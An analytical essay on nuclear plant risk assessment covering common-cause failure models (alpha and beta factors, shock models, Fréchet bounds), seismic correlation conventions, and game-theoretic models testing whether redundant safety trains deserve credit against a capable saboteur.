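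| Generator fails to | Single failures | Double failures | α2 from the counts | α2 with the generic prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 145 | 1 | 0.0068 | 0.0087 |
| Take load | 175 | 0.17 | 0.0010 | 0.0032 |
| Run | 179 | 1.38 | 0.0077 | 0.0091 |

For failures to take load, the prior more than triples the estimate, because it supplies almost three-quarters of the double failures in the calculation. The prior draws on events from 1997 to 2015, so some incidents may influence the result twice, through both the prior and the record.

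These alphas are well below those in the 1998 feedwater example, which would give an α2 of about 0.078 when mapped down to a pair. The current generic estimate for two motor-driven pumps that fail to start is 0.0107. The comparison is rough because the example in the guidelines was chosen to teach the method. But even a small alpha matters when the components are reliable. For a pair of diesels with a total failure probability of 0.00222 each, two independent failures to start have a probability of about 0.000005, while a shared failure has a probability of 0.000019, so the shared cause accounts for four-fifths of the probability that both fail.

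Ma and Zhang's team reports that alphas differ greatly between kinds of equipment, so the laboratory derived separate priors for pumps, valves, strainers, generators and everything else. The prior means for pumps and generators are 40 to 70 percent lower than the generic ones. Those for valves are 20 to 100 percent higher, and those for strainers two to three times higher. The change of prior affects the final estimate less where there are many observed failures. The team prefers the component-specific values to the generic ones and scheduled the next update, with data from 2011 to 2025, for 2026.

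### Alpha factors for separate causes

An ordinary alpha averages over every cause in the database. That is adequate for estimating a plant's overall risk, but less so for grading a lapse by a plant operator. When the NRC grades a lapse, it adjusts the common-cause probability to reflect that the same lapse could have affected all the redundant components. In the feedwater example, once pump A has failed, the probability that the same cause has also disabled B and C is Q3/Qt, which under staggered testing equals α3, or 4.8 percent. The industry objected that if humidity had broken pump A, this figure should not include the chance of a design error.

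O’Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, developed a version of the model that takes causes into account. Idaho National Laboratory later recommended a related one, the *causal alpha-factor model*, to the NRC. It has the same estimator as before, but the analyst applies it to one cause at a time:

αk,i = nk,i / (n1,i + n2,i + … + nm,i)

Here nk,i is the number of events in which cause i disabled exactly k components. If wi is the share of all failure events that had cause i, then the ordinary alpha is the weighted average

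αk = w1αk,1 + w2αk,2 + … + wrαk,r

for r causes. The equality is exact for raw counts. After the analysts add prior distributions they have to rescale the causal alphas to restore it.

The laboratory combined the database's 16 cause codes into five groups: component, design, environment, human and other. The human codes cover accidental actions, inadequate maintenance, and faulty or disregarded procedures; no code covers deliberate damage. For failure to start in a group of two motor-driven pumps, α2 is 0.0107 overall, but 0.0152 for design causes, 0.0194 for human causes and 0.0347 for environmental causes. The overall value is lower than these three because the remaining failures are mostly single ones with internal or unknown causes.

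Across all equipment, the priors for environmental causes are two to three times the generic priors, and those for faults inside the component are about half the generic priors. This is roughly what one would expect, since hot or dirty water can reach several pumps while a worn bearing affects one.

In their review for EPRI, Wishart and colleagues question whether the records can support this much detail. The database allows one cause per event, although many events have several. In an example they take from the database's guidance, a pump fails from high humidity after maintenance staff left its control cabinet badly sealed and a steam leak filled the room with moisture. An analyst could reasonably blame the environment or the crew. The coding is also inconsistent. For one shared failure of three components, the joint record lists a manufacturing error as the cause, while one of the three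 individual records lists wear.

Some of the differences between causes may come from how failures are investigated and recorded. Under "unknown cause", the database has two shared failures and about 438 single ones. Analysts may investigate shared failures more thoroughly and so usually find a cause, which is a simpler explanation than that unknown causes rarely produce shared failures.

The most serious dispute concerns extreme environmental stress, such as debris that clogs a plant's water intake. Between 2006 and 2020 the database recorded 21 shared failures of this kind and about 64 single ones. Wishart's team calculates an α2 of 0.219, more than ten times the generic prior. The reviewers want to exclude these events from the parametric estimates. They argue that intake debris can shut down the reactor and disable the cooling pumps at once, so the risk assessment should treat the pump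 failures as a consequence of the debris, much as it treats damage from a flood or an earthquake. An alpha factor spreads the failures evenly over all initiating events, as though the pumps were equally likely to clog after an ordinary electrical fault. The reviewers' case seems strong here because it follows the IAEA's advice to model known mechanisms explicitly.

The laboratory's researchers are cautious about the causal factors too. Each causal estimate pools dissimilar components and failure modes, and the database's categories often do not match the lapse the NRC is grading. For now, the researchers consider these uncertainties larger than those of the component-specific alphas.

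### How few large failures there are

The number of recorded shared failures in the United States has fallen steeply. In the counts below, which Ma and colleagues published in 2026, a complete failure is one that disabled every component in its group:

| Period | Common-cause failures | Per year | Complete failures | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 | 4.6 |
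| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3.3 | 2 | 0.5 |

The total over 24 years is 405 events, of which 69 were complete. Wishart's team cites 434 for the same period. A drop in the number of events lowers an alpha only if shared failures decline faster than single ones.

The 69 complete failures include some in groups of two, where any shared failure of both components is complete, so fewer than 69 occurred in larger groups. Of the six common-cause events in the diesel data that Degonish lists, the only two complete failures occurred in groups of two. Three others occurred in groups of four or five, and none of those disabled more than two generators outright. An analyst estimating how often a shared cause would disable four generators therefore has to rely on degraded components, events mapped up from smaller groups, and the prior. The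 British analysts who tried to derive alphas for the gas-cooled reactors had the same difficulty.

What counts as a failure is open to argument. Wishart and colleagues found that in 53 of the 164 common-cause failures recorded from 2006 to 2020, an instrument or valve setting had drifted outside its permitted limits. They suspect that much of this equipment would still have worked. The priors leave out these cases, but the overall event totals include them.

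The uncertainty ranges are very wide as a result. Analysts often express such a range as an error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. About a quarter of the causal alphas that Wishart's team reviewed had error factors above 20, and one in twenty had error factors above 10,000. The team recommends removing every alpha with an error factor above 20 and asking experts for an estimate where a model needs one.

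The data also come from one reactor unit at a time, but some risk models apply them to diesels or water pumps at two neighboring units. The laboratory expects this to overstate the risk in most cases, because equipment in different units usually has less in common. It plans to search the records again by site. It has also begun to examine whether operating experience can support estimates for digital controls. Its researchers warn that if shared failures keep getting rarer, they may need a new method to produce meaningful estimates.

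## What "maximally correlated" means

The alpha factors describe trains that occasionally fail together. An attacker who disables every train seems to make their failures *maximally correlated*. Probability theory gives that phrase an exact but narrow meaning, under which two trains can be maximally correlated and still almost never fail.

### The limits on a joint probability

Take two trains, A and B, whose separate failure probabilities are known. Since P(AB) = P(A)P(B|A), and a conditional probability cannot exceed one, the probability that both fail cannot exceed P(A). By the same argument it cannot exceed P(B). There is a lower limit too, because the probability that at least one train fails cannot exceed one. Together these limits are the *Fréchet bounds*, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

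max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(AB) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

If each of two cooling trains fails with probability 0.01, the probability that both fail is between 0 and 0.01. If the failures are independent, it is 0.0001, close to the bottom of that range. With more trains, the upper bound on the probability that all of them fail is still the smallest of the individual probabilities, so for identical trains it stays at Qt, the failure probability of a single train, however many the plant has.

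A beta factor of one reaches the upper bound. In Fleming's formulas, Q1 = (1 − β)Qt becomes zero and Qm = βQt becomes Qt, so no train ever fails alone, and all of them fail together exactly as often as any one fails. For the three feedwater pumps in the NRC's 1998 example, each with a Qt of 0.00165, all three would be out of action with probability 0.00165 if β were 1. The two spare pumps would add no protection, though the plant would be no worse off than with a single pump.

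The correlation between two failures is

[P(AB) − P(A)P(B)] / √[P(A)(1 − P(A)) P(B)(1 − P(B))]

The correlation coefficient between two trains' failures is zero if the trains are independent, and one if they are identical and their joint failure probability is at its upper bound. For trains that rarely fail, it is close to β. With Qt = 0.01 and β = 0.05, it is (0.00059 − 0.0001)/0.0099, or about 0.05.

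The failures of two unequally reliable trains cannot have a correlation of one. If A fails with probability 0.01 and B with probability 0.002, the probability that both fail is at most 0.002, the upper Fréchet bound. At that bound, A fails whenever B does, but the correlation is only 0.45. "Maximally correlated" is therefore better read as "at the upper Fréchet bound" than as "with a correlation of one".

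The upper bound is the worst case only when either train alone can do the job. If the plant needs both trains and each has a Qt of 0.01, full dependence lowers the probability that the function fails from 0.0199, the value for independent trains, to 0.01.

### Lethal and non-lethal shocks

A beta factor of one describes a pattern of failures without explaining how it arises. Vesely's shock model of 1977, the *binomial failure rate model*, includes a simple mechanism. Atwood (1980), in *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model*, worked out how to estimate its parameters. Each of m components fails on its own at a constant rate λ. Shocks also hit the whole group at a constant average rate μ, and each shock fails each component with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that a shock fails exactly k components is then

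rk = C(m, k) p^k (1 − p)^(m − k)

Shared failures of k components occur at the rate μrk. Single failures occur at the rate mλ + μr1, because a shock may disable only one component.

Suppose 64 shocks hit a group of three pumps, and p is 0.25. On average, 27 shocks disable nothing, 27 disable one pump, nine disable two and one disables all three. The plant's records would show only ten shared failures, because the shocks that disable nothing leave no trace and those that disable one pump look like ordinary breakdowns. Atwood's example is a report of dirt in a valve, which could describe an isolated fault or a shared cause that happened to stop only one valve.

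An analyst who looked only at the ten shared failures would overestimate p. They disabled 21 pumps out of a possible 30, which suggests a p of 0.7. For three components, Atwood's estimator corrects for the missing shocks:

p = 3(s − 2n) / (2s − 3n)

Here n is the number of shared failures and s is the number of components that failed in them. With n = 10 and s = 21, the formula gives 3/12, or 0.25.

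In this model, the chance of losing a whole group falls quickly as the group grows. A shock with p = 0.25 fails all of three components one time in 64, but all of six only one time in 4,096. Atwood tested the model on control rods, which operators insert into a reactor's core to stop the chain reaction. The data came from eight US boiling-water reactors with 177 or 185 rods each. The four events that affected more than one rod affected 2, 2, 3 and 96 rods. The single value of p that best fitted all four was about 0.145, which implies that a typical shock should affect about 26 rods, and none of the events came close to that. Atwood put the chance of such an uneven split at about 5 in 10^49 and concluded that the event with 96 rods did not belong to the same model as the others. Atwood did not believe the incident report's suggestion that oil had leaked past 96 piston seals independently.

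Kelly and Hemphill explain that Atwood added *lethal shocks*, which are certain to fail every component, because the original model underestimated the probability of losing the whole group. If lethal shocks arrive at the rate ω (omega), the whole group fails from shared causes at the rate

μp^m + ω

Only the first term shrinks as the group grows, so ω sets a floor much as βQt does in the beta-factor model. The control-rod event left 81 of that reactor's 177 rods unaffected, so it was not a lethal shock in this strict sense, but it was far too severe for the fitted non-lethal shocks.

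The two types of shock are hard to tell apart when there are few data. If the analyst of the three pumps decided that the one triple failure came from a lethal shock, nine double failures would remain. The formula would then give p = 0, which cannot be right, because a shock with p = 0 disables nothing. Kelly and Hemphill often got this result in their simulations and treated p as impossible to estimate in those cases.

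Picoco and Rychkov (2024) applied the extended model to four emergency diesel generators in *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA*. They converted US alpha factors into shock rates and obtained 0.0000871 non-lethal shocks per hour, each with a p of 0.49, and 0.00000204 lethal shocks per hour. A non-lethal shock fails all four generators only about 6 percent of the time, but non-lethal shocks are 43 times as frequent as lethal ones, so by these figures they cause about 70 percent of the shared failures of all four. The loss of every train is therefore weak evidence that the cause was certain to disable them all.

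A lethal shock does not have to stop everything at once. In the 24-hour missions that Picoco and Rychkov simulated, the generators failed at different times after a lethal shock, but all of them failed before the mission ended.

### A successful attack as a lethal shock

A lethal shock is an event that causes every component to fail with certainty. If a "successful" attack is one that leaves no train working, it is a lethal shock by definition. Whether real attackers can achieve that is a question of fact. Even for a successful attack, the dependence between trains is distinct from how likely each train is to fail and from the choice of time and target.

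With β = 1 and Qt = 0.00165, all the feedwater pumps fail together with probability 0.00165, or about once in 600 demands. Given a successful attack, they all fail with probability 1. In both cases no pump fails without the others, but the attack also raises each pump's failure probability about 600-fold. An analyst cannot represent this increase by raising β, because β has no effect on Qt. Once Qt is 1, β no longer matters, because every pump is certain to fail whether or not the failures are dependent.

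Timing is a separate matter because the shocks in these models arrive without regard to what else is happening at the plant. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 20 years on average. Suppose also that some event disables all its backup generators once in 10,000 years, and that the damage stays hidden for half a month. If the timing is unrelated to the state of the grid, a loss of grid power will begin during the hidden damage about once in 4.8 million years. If someone arranges for the damage always to coincide with a loss of grid power, the plant has neither source once in 10,000 years. That is 480 times as often, although the generators fail just as frequently and are just as dependent on each other. (These frequencies are invented.)

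The choice of target matters because analysts group components by similarity. The fault tree for the simple cooling system therefore contains a shared event for pumps A and B but none for pump A and valve B, although losing that pair also defeats both trains. Ordinary causes seldom disable one pump and the opposite valve together, so the omission does little harm in a normal PRA. An attacker could choose that pair, or the tank that both trains share, and the beta factor for the pumps gives no information about either choice.

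### Mixing attacks with ordinary failures

An analyst looking ahead does not know whether an attack will happen, so the overall failure probability has to average over both possibilities. As an illustration, let an attack that fails both of two trains have probability 0.0001, and let each train otherwise fail independently with probability 0.001. Then

P(AB) = 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001² ≈ 0.000101

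P(A) = 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0011

and the correlation is (0.000101 − 0.0011²) / (0.0011 × 0.9989), or about 0.09. The attack accounts for 99 percent of the cases in which both trains fail, but for only 9 percent of the failures of train A. When A fails, the reason is usually an ordinary fault, and B is usually still working.

The correlation is a poor measure of the attacker's power. In every row of the table below, an attack disables both trains with certainty:

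| Probability of an attack | Probability that a train fails otherwise | Both trains fail | Share of double failures due to attack | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.000011 | 91% | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.000101 | 99% | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001001 | 99.9% | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.000200 | 50% | 0.01 |

The correlation rises when attacks become more frequent and falls when the trains become less reliable. The last row has the same attack as the second but less reliable trains.

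Once the attack has happened, P(A), P(B) and P(AB) are all 1. The correlation is then undefined, because both trains always fail and the formula gives zero divided by zero. The two Fréchet bounds also coincide at 1, so dependence cannot change the joint probability. The failures are formally independent, since P(AB) = P(A)P(B), and they are assumed to be independent without an attack too. The correlation of 0.09 therefore comes entirely from not knowing whether an attack will happen.

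"Maximally correlated" thus accurately describes successful attacks as a cause of failure. If they were the only cause, no train would ever fail alone, β would be one and the joint probability would be at its upper bound. The phrase is misleading when applied to the trains in general, whose overall correlation may be close to zero, or to the trains during an attack, when their correlation is undefined. It can also lead an analyst to set β to one in the illustration to allow for the attacker. This would count every ordinary breakdown as a shared failure and put the probability of losing both trains at 0.0011, which is eleven times too high.

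### Full correlation in seismic risk assessment

By convention, analysts of earthquake risk already treat some trains as maximally correlated. Modelling the earthquake as a separate cause accounts for the shaking of the whole plant, but it does not determine whether two similar pumps, shaken equally hard, will fail or survive together.

Seismic risk assessments usually assume "one fails, all fail" for identical equipment in the same place and complete independence for everything else, according to *Correlation of Seismic Performance in Similar SSCs (Structures, Systems, and Components)* (Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues, 2017). Nakano, Kariya and Ohtori also call it common practice to treat redundant components as completely correlated, although the true correlation is probably partial. The convention goes back to rules of thumb that Michael Bohn derived from a 1977–1982 research program at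 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. One version included intermediate correlations of 0.5 and 0.75, but practitioners have almost always used only zero and one.

Very little direct evidence exists for or against the rule. Budnitz and colleagues found almost no data on how several components perform under the same ground motion. Laboratories often tested a single item, and much of the testing stopped before the shaking was strong enough to break it. Earthquake records contain few cases at the strengths that matter most. The best support comes from analysis. A detailed study for the Diablo Canyon plant in California concluded that identical components should be treated as responding alike even in different buildings, except at high vibration frequencies. It also concluded that adjacent components with different natural frequencies could be treated as independent.

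Budnitz's team recommended a method that allows for partial dependence. The analyst divides the uncertainty about each component into a part it shares with the others, such as how the building amplifies the shaking, and a part of its own. For a given value of the shared part, the analyst treats the failures as independent, and then averages over all its possible values. The team calculated how often an earthquake would fail all of three components, in events per million years:

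| Three components | Independent | Partly dependent | Fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, side by side | 1.02 | 1.15 | 4.16 |
| Identical, on different floors | 0.61 | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Different, side by side | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Different, on different floors | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

For identical components side by side, the convention gives 3.6 times the partial estimate, and the partial estimate is only 13 percent above the figure for independence. This is a reason to doubt the convention for groups of three, but it doesn't disprove it. No data or fixed rules exist for deciding how much of the uncertainty is shared, so the middle column depends on judgment. The calculation is also imprecise. In the last row, the figure for partial dependence is slightly below the one for independence, which the team attributes to the numerical integration. The team expects full dependence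 to be close to the truth for two identical items a few meters apart, but unlikely to be right for four pumps in a row.

Assuming full dependence is cautious only when one surviving component is enough. When the loss of any one of the three would defeat the function, the team's figure is lower for fully dependent components (4.34 per million years) than for independent ones (7.79). The assumption can also hide the value of a spare, because if identical pumps are assumed always to fail together in an earthquake, taking one out of service for repair appears to add no seismic risk.

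An early sensitivity study found that the choice of assumption made little difference to the estimated core damage frequency, because a few weak single components dominated the result. Budnitz and colleagues doubt that this still holds at many plants, because owners have strengthened their equipment over the decades.

The effect of the assumption also depends on the strength of the shaking. If each of three pumps has a 5 percent chance of failing, all three fail with probability 0.000125 under independence and 0.05 under full dependence, a 400-fold difference. If each has a 90 percent chance, the figures are 0.73 and 0.90. Experts at a workshop the team held in 2011 judged that dependence matters most when a component's chance of failure is between about 5 percent and 25 or 35 percent. In the strongest earthquakes, the pumps will probably all fail anyway, so the choice of correlation hardly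 changes the answer. A successful attack is the limiting case, in which each pump's chance of failure is 100 percent and the answer is the same under any correlation.

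## The argument that an attacker is the extreme common cause

A successful attack can be called a lethal shock whether it is easy or hard to carry out. The argument about attackers is the stronger claim that anyone competent enough to defeat one train can defeat the others too, and that redundancy therefore deserves no numerical credit against sabotage.

### The Los Alamos statement

An early version of the argument appears in *Reactor Safety*, the Summer/Fall 1981 issue of Los Alamos National Laboratory's magazine, *Los Alamos Science*. Three staff members who had helped the NRC review plant security wrote the issue's article on sabotage. The NRC's 1977 security rules required plant owners to plan for a small group of dedicated, well-equipped and well-trained attackers, possibly with help from an insider.

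The article argues that a trained team with knowledge of a nuclear plant could get round its many spare control, safety and shutdown systems by deliberately causing several failures in one system. Designers added those spares to cope with accidental single failures. The article likens such an attack to the common-mode failure that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had brought to attention. It concedes that the spares and the plant's large, strong components make the plant look like a difficult target.

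The comparison with Three Mile Island is loose. As Los Alamos Science describes the accident, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators believed the system was filling up, so they sharply reduced the flow from the high-pressure injection pumps. An analyst would hesitate to record this as a common-cause failure, because the pumps had not broken down. Yet the operators cut the flow from all of them because of one mistaken belief, and an extra pump would not have helped, because they would have throttled it too. An attacker's intention can likewise link equipment failures that have no shared physical cause.

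Later writers put more weight on the attacker's ability to adapt. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, contrasts random hazards and human errors with intelligent people, who may think of a strategy that the designers missed. Bier, Cox and Azaiez (2009), in *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats*, argue that routine use of probabilistic risk analysis is typically inadequate for security because it treats the hazard as static. They suggest that if all American post offices had installed equipment to sterilize anthrax, an attacker who knew this might have used a private courier. An analyst who adds the new equipment to a risk model but keeps the old attack will therefore overestimate the improvement. They recommend combining reliability models with game theory, but do not claim that redundancy is worthless.

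### The argument step by step

Let v be the probability that a given train is lost in an attack. If attacks on N trains succeed or fail independently, and each train has the same v, the probability of losing them all is v^N. "No numerical credit" means that this probability is v however many trains there are. In the language of probability bounds, the trains are at the upper Fréchet bound once an attack has begun. The argument for this has four premises:

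1. Redundancy earns its credit from independence.
2. An attacker aims at the function, and can learn which combinations of failures defeat it.
3. An attacker can supply the coupling that separated or diverse trains lack.
4. An attacker can choose the moment, for instance when one train is out for maintenance.

Los Alamos Science illustrates how an attacker would use such combinations with the example of a saboteur who wants to leave a house without heat. The house has a gas furnace and a wood stove, which differ in design and stand in different rooms. The saboteur draws a fault tree and finds five ways to stop the furnace from heating the house and three ways to stop the stove, which makes fifteen pairs of actions. The furnace and the stove would probably have no shared event in a common-cause model, like the pump and the opposite valve in the cooling example, but the saboteur can choose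 any of the fifteen pairs. One pair can be carried out without leaving the living room, because the thermostat that controls the furnace is in the same room as the stove.

These premises are enough to show that multiplying the trains' ordinary failure probabilities gives the wrong figure for an attack. Showing that the right figure is v requires a fifth premise, that whatever defeats one train is certain to defeat the next. The argument usually leaves this premise unstated, and most objections concern it.

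If a "competent" attack means one that succeeds against every train, the conclusion is true by definition, but it doesn't show what any real group could do. A useful definition has to describe the attackers' abilities before anyone knows the outcome. Bunn notes that a guard force highly effective against three well-trained attackers may be grossly insufficient against ten. Bier, Cox and Azaiez describe a US method for rating industrial sites that calculates a "conditional risk" by assuming that an attack takes place. The method leaves out the attackers' intent, but an analyst still has to assess their capabilities and likelihood of success.

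### Limited knowledge, people and time

McCrory, Parks and Hutchinson, in *An Adversary's View of Your Digital System*, show how much those capabilities vary. They grade eight kinds of attacker described in international guidance on computer security at nuclear facilities. A recreational hacker works alone for days or weeks and knows little about computers, physical security or nuclear engineering. A disgruntled employee also works alone but starts with moderate knowledge and access. A terrorist group may spend months or years, with moderate knowledge and access. A state can employ hundreds of technical staff for years or decades. McCrory and colleagues also warn designers not to assume that attackers share their values and would shrink from grave consequences. But a lone employee who is willing to cause such consequences still lacks the means of a state.

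Even specialists can find it hard to tell which combinations defeat a safety function. During the NRC's security reviews, one cooling system was initially considered so important that it needed the strictest protection against damage. Some plant operators objected that another system could take over. Los Alamos Science reports that engineers had to simulate the flow of heat and water through the reactor to settle the matter, and that the operators were right for the reactor they studied. An attacker who had relied on the first assessment would have picked a combination that did not work. But attackers need only one combination that works, and if they have the people and the time, they can allow for uncertainty by disabling more equipment than necessary.

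Learning about the plant also takes resources. *Intelligence and impact contests in systems with redundancy, false targets* models an attacker who divides a budget between intelligence and the attack itself. An attacker who wins the intelligence contest can tell real elements from decoys and destroy the unprotected ones with negligible effort, while one who loses it may spend effort on the wrong targets.

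Each additional act gives the defenders another opportunity to stop the attack. Suppose they stop it with probability d at each act, and an act they do not stop works with probability s. The chance of disabling N trains is then [(1 − d)s]^N. With d = 0.1 and s = 0.9, it is 0.81 for one train, 0.66 for two, 0.53 for three and 0.43 for four, so even these quite capable attackers fail against four trains more often than they succeed.

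An attacker who works slowly has to keep the first act hidden until the last one is complete. Los Alamos Science recounts a case at an American plant where operators found locks and chains missing from valves on all three auxiliary feedwater pumps. The valves were still in their normal, open position, and the plant was unaffected. The article gives no definite cause. If someone was preparing sabotage, they had reached all three pumps, which fits the argument, but the operators noticed before any harm was done. Afterwards the operators checked key equipment every two to four hours. With checks that frequent, a fault that appears at a random time stays hidden for one to two hours on average, compared with half a month under monthly testing.

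In a fast attack, the extra time matters more than concealment. The article describes EASI, a method from Sandia National Laboratories that compares the time attackers need with the time guards need to intercept them. In its example, the guards need 12 minutes. If a door delays the attackers for 4 minutes, the guards have about a 5 percent chance of interrupting them. If the door adds another 12 minutes, for a total of 16, the chance is nearly 90 percent. A second train in another room could also add 12 minutes, if the attackers visit the rooms one after the other. A larger team could split up, so the number of attackers matters as much as their skill.

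### Shared plans and chosen moments

The formula [(1 − d)s]^N itself overstates the benefit of redundancy, because it treats the acts as independent trials. If two pumps are identical, the attackers' method will probably work on both or fail on both, since it relies on the same understanding of how the pumps work. The attackers' knowledge, tools and plan are shared causes of success, just as a faulty maintenance procedure is a shared cause of failure.

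Suppose the plan is sound with probability 0.7, and a sound plan disables each train with probability 0.95. Any one train then succumbs with probability 0.665. The table compares this with attacks that have the same chance against one train but succeed or fail independently:

| Trains | All lost if the acts are independent | All lost if the acts share a plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| 2 | 0.442 | 0.632 |
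| 3 | 0.294 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.196 | 0.570 |

With a shared plan, three extra trains reduce the chance of total loss by only about a seventh. This is close to what the argument claims, though the reason lies in the attackers' knowledge and tools and need not involve any shared feature of the trains. Diversity makes it harder for one method to work everywhere. (The probabilities are invented, and no published record of attacks would allow anyone to estimate them in the way that analysts estimate alpha factors.)

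Attackers may also be unsure whether an act has worked. *Parallel systems under two sequential attacks with imperfect detection of the first attack outcome* (Levitin and Hausken, 2012) models an attacker who can use all their resources at once or save some for a second attempt. A second attempt is most useful if the attacker knows which elements survived the first. If a damaged pump appears to have failed but still runs, the attacker may leave it alone, and that one pump may be enough to keep the system working.

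An attacker gains an advantage by choosing when to strike, but the advantage is limited. Suppose an attack defeats each working train with probability 0.5, independently, and that each of three trains is out for maintenance 1 percent of the time, never two at once. An attack at a random time disables the whole system with probability 0.129. An attack during maintenance has only two trains to defeat, so the probability rises to 0.25. The timing removes the protection of one train, which is serious in a system of two and less so in a system of four. Waiting for the right day also requires information about the schedule and leaves more time for someone to notice the preparations.

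### A contest for each train

The strongest reply to the argument comes from models in which attacker and defender both spend resources on each train. Kjell Hausken of the University of Stavanger and Gregory Levitin of the Israel Electric Corporation have developed many of them. Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, calculates the outcome with a *contest success function*. If the attacker puts effort T into a train and the defender puts effort t into protecting it, the train is lost with probability

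v = T^m / (T^m + t^m)

The exponent m is the *contest intensity*, which determines how much an advantage in effort improves the chance of winning. If the attacker makes twice as much effort as the defender, v is 0.67 when m = 1 and 0.89 when m = 3. When m = 0, effort makes no difference and v is 0.5. In the limit of infinite m, the side that makes slightly more effort is certain to win.

Hausken expects high intensity where the parts of a target are concentrated, and low intensity where they are dispersed and easy to defend, so that neither side can gain a decisive advantage. In Hausken's examples, trenches and machine guns kept the intensity low in the First World War, while aircraft, tanks and mechanized infantry raised it in the Second.

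If both sides have equal resources and spread them evenly over N separate trains, any one of which can do the job, their efforts are equal at every train. Then v is 0.5 for any positive m, and the attacker disables the whole system with probability 0.5^N. With four trains that is 0.0625, an eighth of the probability with one train. Adding trains doesn't change the ratio of effort between the two sides, but it lowers the attacker's chance of success because the attacker has to win the contest at every train.

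A stronger attacker reduces this benefit:

| Attacker's resources relative to the defender's | m | 1 train | 2 trains | 3 trains | 4 trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | any | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Double | 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Double | 3 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Ten times | 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Ten times | 2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The claim that redundancy deserves no credit is nearly right in the last row, where redundancy is worth almost nothing, but badly wrong in the first. Whether the argument holds therefore depends on how far the attacker outmatches the defender and how decisive that advantage is. A design basis threat gives some information about the first of these, but the second is harder to establish. Hausken calls the choice of m and of the formula itself an empirical question, and offers no data from nuclear plants. The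 value of 0.5 for an even contest follows from the symmetry of the formula and is not an estimate of what would happen in an attack.

Under this formula, any effort by the attacker is certain to destroy a train that the defender makes no effort to protect, which is a poor fit for a nuclear plant. Hausken gives an alternative, built from exponentials of the attacker's and defender's efforts, in which an undefended component still has some chance of surviving. That is more realistic for equipment that is strong to begin with.

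An attacker who knows where the defender has put its effort can be much more likely to take every train. Suppose each side has one unit of effort, there are two trains, and m is 3. If the defender puts everything into one train and the attacker splits its effort evenly, the attacker takes the undefended train but has only a 0.11 probability of taking the other. If the attacker learns which train the defender has chosen, it can put nearly all its effort into the defended train, and the probability of losing both rises to about 0.5.

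### When one act reaches every train

The probability of total loss is 0.5^N only if the attacker faces a separate contest for each of the N trains. If a single act defeats either every train or none, there is one contest, and the probability is 0.5 however many trains the plant has. A software exploit that works on identical processors might come close to this case.

In an intermediate case, the attacker's effort applies to every train but may succeed against only some of them. Hausken (2019), in *Special versus General Protection and Attack of Two Assets*, distinguishes special effort, which works on one asset, from general effort, which works on both. For example, a bank robber who knows only about vaults has a special skill, while a bulldozer threatens several kinds of asset at once. For each asset, the contest success function adds the attacker's general effort to the attacker's special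 effort against that asset, and does the same for the defender.

A player chooses between general and special effort by comparing their unit costs. The player uses only general effort if a unit of it costs no more than a unit of special effort on the asset where special effort costs less. If it costs at least as much as a unit of special effort on each asset combined, the player uses no general effort. Between these limits, the player combines general effort with special effort on the asset where special effort costs less. A single act that reaches every asset is therefore attractive only if it is not much harder than the separate acts it replaces.

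In Hausken's paper the damage to the two assets adds up, but the same formula can describe redundant trains. Let m be 1, and give each side one unit of resources. The defender divides it among the trains, while the attacker's whole unit counts against every train. Each train is then lost with probability N/(N + 1), and all of them with probability [N/(N + 1)]^N:

| Trains | Separate effort against each train | General effort, separate outcomes | One act, one outcome |
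|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Even with an unlimited number of trains, the figure in the middle column falls only to about 0.37. Each new train is another contest the attacker must win, but it also leaves less protection for the others, while the attacker's effort applies in full to every train. If the defender could also use general effort, so that one measure protected every train in full, the figures would return to those in the first column.

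The argument about attackers is therefore most convincing where general effort takes few resources. In the 2007 paper, Hausken assumes that components are independent. Where they are not, Hausken's rule is to combine strongly dependent parts into larger components until the resulting components are independent enough. By this rule, four trains that the same act would disable count as one component. N should be the number of separate contests the attacker must win, which may be smaller than the number of trains on the plant's drawings.

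### More trains or stronger ones

The contest models so far take the trains as given, but an owner has to pay for each one. *Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems* (Levitin and Hausken, 2008) models a defender who divides a fixed resource between adding redundant elements and protecting them. The attacker spreads effort evenly over all the elements or a chosen subset.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Each side has ten units, a train costs two, and the defender spends whatever is left on protection, divided evenly. One train leaves eight units for protecting it. Four trains leave only two, or half a unit each. Since the attacker must disable every train, the ten units of attack go evenly to all of them. The probability of total loss is:

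| Trains | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.999 |

At low intensity, the owner should build three trains. At m = 2 the owner should build two, and at m = 5 only one, with all the remaining money spent on protecting it. Protection is the better investment when extra trains are expensive or when slightly less effort than the opponent's greatly reduces the chance of winning a contest. Otherwise, redundancy is better.

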